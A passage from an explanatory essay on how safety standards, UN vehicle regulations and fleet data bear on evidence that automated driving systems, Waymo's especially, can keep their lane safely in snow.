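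Under ISO/PAS 8800, a standard for AI in road vehicles published in December 2024, a dataset has its own safety requirements. Engineers have to derive these from the system's intended use, check the data against them, and investigate gaps and biases. For a policy meant for snow, one requirement might be recordings from at least 30 storms, with the path of the wheel tracks as the label. The training and test data should also be independent of each other, and two recordings of the same snowfall would not be.

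AMLAS, a University of York method published in 2021, guides developers in building a safety argument for a machine-learned component, from its role in the system to its deployment. Developers check whether their data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Snow data can be irrelevant because they come from another continent's roads, incomplete because none were recorded at night, inaccurate because images repainted to show snow keep their dry-road steering labels, or unbalanced because one afternoon supplies most of the frames. AMLAS also separates the data that developers use for their own testing from verification data that they should not see. This separation is useful for rare weather, when developers may be strongly tempted to train on the last few snowy recordings.

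UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers the complete vehicle and is meant for systems that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case and lists many topics that developers must either address or explain leaving out, including weather and departures from the operational design domain. It also asks for safety performance indicators, measurements that would show a claim in the safety case to be false. One indicator could be the number of lane departures per 10,000 km on packed snow, with a limit above which the company stops driving on it. An assessor checks whether the safety case is well made, so meeting the standard does not mean that the car has reached a particular level of safety.

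### Weather in UN Regulations 79, 157 and 171

Type approval is official permission to sell a kind of vehicle. In Europe, Japan and many other countries, it depends on UN regulations, three of which deal with lane keeping.

Regulation 79, on steering equipment, covers lane-keeping assistance in which the driver stays in charge. The manufacturer declares the boundary conditions within which the system works. Within those conditions, the car must not cross a lane marking while its sideways acceleration is below a declared maximum. The tests take place on a flat, dry surface with good grip and in visibility that allows safe driving. A car can therefore pass them without steering in rain, and approval is no evidence of how the system behaves on snow.

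Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping on motorways, where the system drives and the person behind the wheel does not have to watch the road. It originally applied up to 60 km/h, and an amendment raised this to 130 km/h. Its weather provisions are much stronger. The car has to adapt its speed to conditions such as bad weather. It also needs strategies to detect conditions that shorten the range of its sensors and compensate for them, for example by preventing the system from switching on, slowing down or handing back control. Bad weather is one of the unplanned events that call for a handover.

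If the driver does not respond to the handover request, the car normally keeps driving for at least 10 seconds before it begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, such as a controlled stop. At 130 km/h it covers 361 metres in 10 seconds, possibly in the weather that prompted the request. A safety argument for this system therefore needs evidence of how it steers just outside its stated conditions as well as inside them.

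Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers driver control assistance systems, which can steer and control speed while the driver supervises. Manufacturers must describe the system's boundaries, and the system must inform the driver when it detects that it has reached one. Manufacturers must also monitor and report on safety-relevant events after release. How much evidence a manufacturer provides for snow depends largely on what it declares and what the approval authority asks for.

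Outsiders may not be able to check that evidence. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, reports that the Netherlands approved Tesla's FSD Supervised under Regulation 171 in April 2026 and sealed its safety review at Tesla's request. Tesla also blacked out the operating area field in two American crash reports, so readers cannot tell whether the car was inside its stated conditions when it crashed.

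The Council of the European Union listed possible amendments to all three regulations for a June 2026 session of the UN's vehicle standards forum, so newer approvals may follow somewhat different wording.

### The automated-driving rules of 2026

On 24 June, at that session, the forum adopted the first worldwide rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of a UN Regulation and a Global Technical Regulation, both based on a safety case. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes common safety requirements and a shared method for validating the vehicles.

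The UN Regulation was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) circulated it to member countries in a notice dated 30 July as draft Regulation No. 185, a provisional number. It counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months, so the earliest adoption date is about the end of January 2027.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the Global Technical Regulation. Manufacturers need a safety management system, tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, a safety case for the entire driving task, and monitoring and reporting after release. These requirements are close to the chain of claims set out above and go well beyond a lane-keeping test on a dry track. Their value for driving in snow will depend on how strictly the authorities examine each claim. An assessor who accepts one average over all weather would miss the error in the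 Estonian example. The international motoring federation's statement, *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (FIA, 2026), welcomes the rules but calls them the beginning of an evolving framework rather than definitive validation of the technology.

According to The Next Web's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa*, the European Union's rules for approving automated driving systems, Regulation 2022/1426, include environmental restrictions in the definition of the operational design domain and require a minimum risk manoeuvre at the boundary of that domain. A company that wants to drive in a Bavarian winter therefore needs an approval that covers those conditions. In the United States, by the same account, the company judges whether its software can handle snow.

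### Stopping for storms, or adding snow step by step

A developer with too little evidence for some kind of weather can keep its cars out of that weather instead of making a claim about how they steer in it. This requires a forecast or monitor that is right often enough, and somewhere safe for the car to go when the forecast is wrong.

In November 2026, Waymo suspended its San Francisco Bay Area service once during a storm and once ahead of forecast bad weather. On 18 November, several of its driverless taxis could not get through streets flooded by a storm and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Waymo then suspended the service, which CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026) attributes to heavy rain and local flooding. According to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco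 Bay Area* (2026), the company paused the service again from 4 a.m. on 23 November because severe rain and unusually high tides were forecast.

Flooded streets are more of a routing problem than a lane-keeping one, but the difference between the two dates applies to snow as well. A pause based on a forecast keeps the cars out of the weather, but if the pause comes after they have met it, safety depends on how they behave in the meantime. Pausing also leaves people without the service when they may least want to walk, and the company collects no driving data from the storm.

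The alternative is to extend the domain one condition at a time, with enough evidence for each. Waymo's winter programme is the most detailed public example. In October 2025 Waymo described four steps, which were to understand the conditions, design a system that works across them, validate it, and then expand the service with guidelines about when cars will operate. Waymo distinguishes icy streets, well-ploughed roads, tyre tracks, light dustings, falling snow and slush. Its software is meant to tell snow, slush, ice and normal road surface apart, and to reduce speed, acceleration and braking when it detects less grip. Cars also share their measurements with the rest of the fleet in the same city. Waymo does some of the testing on closed courses, where it can make a car lose traction on ice without endangering anyone, and some in simulation during the summer.

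These steps address most links in the argument, and the attention to grip is a real advance on a policy that only steers. But the public evidence on performance is thin. Waymo had driven "tens of thousands of miles" in snow by then. If the figure was 50,000 miles (about 80,000 km) with no lane departures, the rule of three would support a claim of fewer than one departure per 27,000 km, averaged over all six kinds of winter road. If the distance was split equally among them, the claim for each would be fewer than one per 4,500 km. Waymo does not give a failure count for these miles or break them down by condition or software version.

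In February 2026, Waymo announced the start of driverless operation with its sixth-generation system, which has heated and self-cleaning sensors and is intended for places with extreme winter weather (Waymo, 2026). According to Waymo's *Back to Boston* (2026), the company was also validating the system in some of the snowiest American cities. In March it released videos of its cars in snow in six cities, including Denver and Detroit, according to Westword. Such videos show that a car can drive in snow at least some of the time, but they cannot be used to estimate a failure rate because the company chooses which ones to release.

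Public rides in Denver began in September. Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026) puts the total at 14 cities. The Denver service started with dozens of cars, selected riders and an area of 60 square miles (155 square kilometres), according to The Colorado Sun (2026). Denver averages about 56 inches of snow a year, while Nashville, the coldest of Waymo's earlier cities, gets less than five. But as The Next Web notes, the company did not say whether its Denver cars would drive in snow, only that its vehicles are designed to come to a safe stop when conditions deteriorate. The launch alone therefore doesn't show that they will drive in snow. If the cars stay parked on snowy days, the Denver service will add to Waymo's mileage but not to the evidence about snow.

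The announcement also mentions that Waymo's cars have 94% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than human drivers. This is impressive for the driving it covers, but so little of that driving can have been on snow that a poor record there would hardly change the figure. The small share of snow in the Estonian average hides most of the difference in the same way.

Even a very good winter for Waymo in Denver would be limited evidence for behaviour cloning, because Waymo adds reinforcement learning to what its models learn from recordings. Success on snow would show that the whole system, including its sensors, speed control and rules about when to stop, can work in those conditions. It would not show how far copying recorded drivers can go by itself.

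### Is a large enough fleet sufficient?

The argument for relying on fleets is that many vehicles together can record plenty of weather that any one of them rarely meets. Denver7's *Despite not-so-snowy winter, Waymo still steering toward 2026 Denver rollout* addresses the worry that Denver had too little snow for practice by quoting Waymo, which told the local television station that what one vehicle learns benefits the entire fleet, whether it is driving through snow in Minneapolis or a cold spell in Florida.

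A large fleet can collect snow driving faster than any research team could. In February 2026, Waymo wrote that it was driving millions of miles a week. Suppose a fleet drives 3 million km a week and 0.5% of that is in snow, averaged over the year. At that average rate, it collects 15,000 km of snow driving a week and reaches the 30,000 km needed for the example claim in two weeks. A large fleet also meets many storms in many cities, which makes its recordings more independent of one another, and it encounters conditions that nobody had thought to list.

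Scale helps much less with the rarest conditions. According to *Is Waymo ready for winter?*, snow often makes up less than 5% of Waymo's driving data and rarer conditions only a fraction of a percent, so the company uses AI methods to augment the data. If freezing rain at night is 0.001% of the driving, the same imaginary fleet would record 30 km of it a week and take 19 years to reach 30,000 km, by which time its cars and software would have changed.

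A fleet's safety record also depends on when the fleet drives. If a company pauses in the worst storms, its total for "snow" will cover only the milder ones and overstate how well the driving policy would do on a randomly chosen snowy day. With driver assistance, many customers will switch the system off when the road starts to look bad, so the kilometres it drives in snow are also the easier ones.

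The claim that the whole fleet can learn from one car is also about training, and it may well be true. If a car in Minneapolis records a new kind of slush, retraining on that recording can improve every car in the fleet. But we need data from distance the new version has driven itself to tell whether it performs better in Denver, where the wheel tracks and drivers are different.

Fleet data are likely to be the best evidence anyone will have for ordinary snow, provided a company breaks them down by condition. Outsiders could check a safety claim based on them only if the company published the distance driven in each kind of snow, the number of separate storms, the failures, the software version and the hours when it kept its cars off the road. No company appears to publish all of these.
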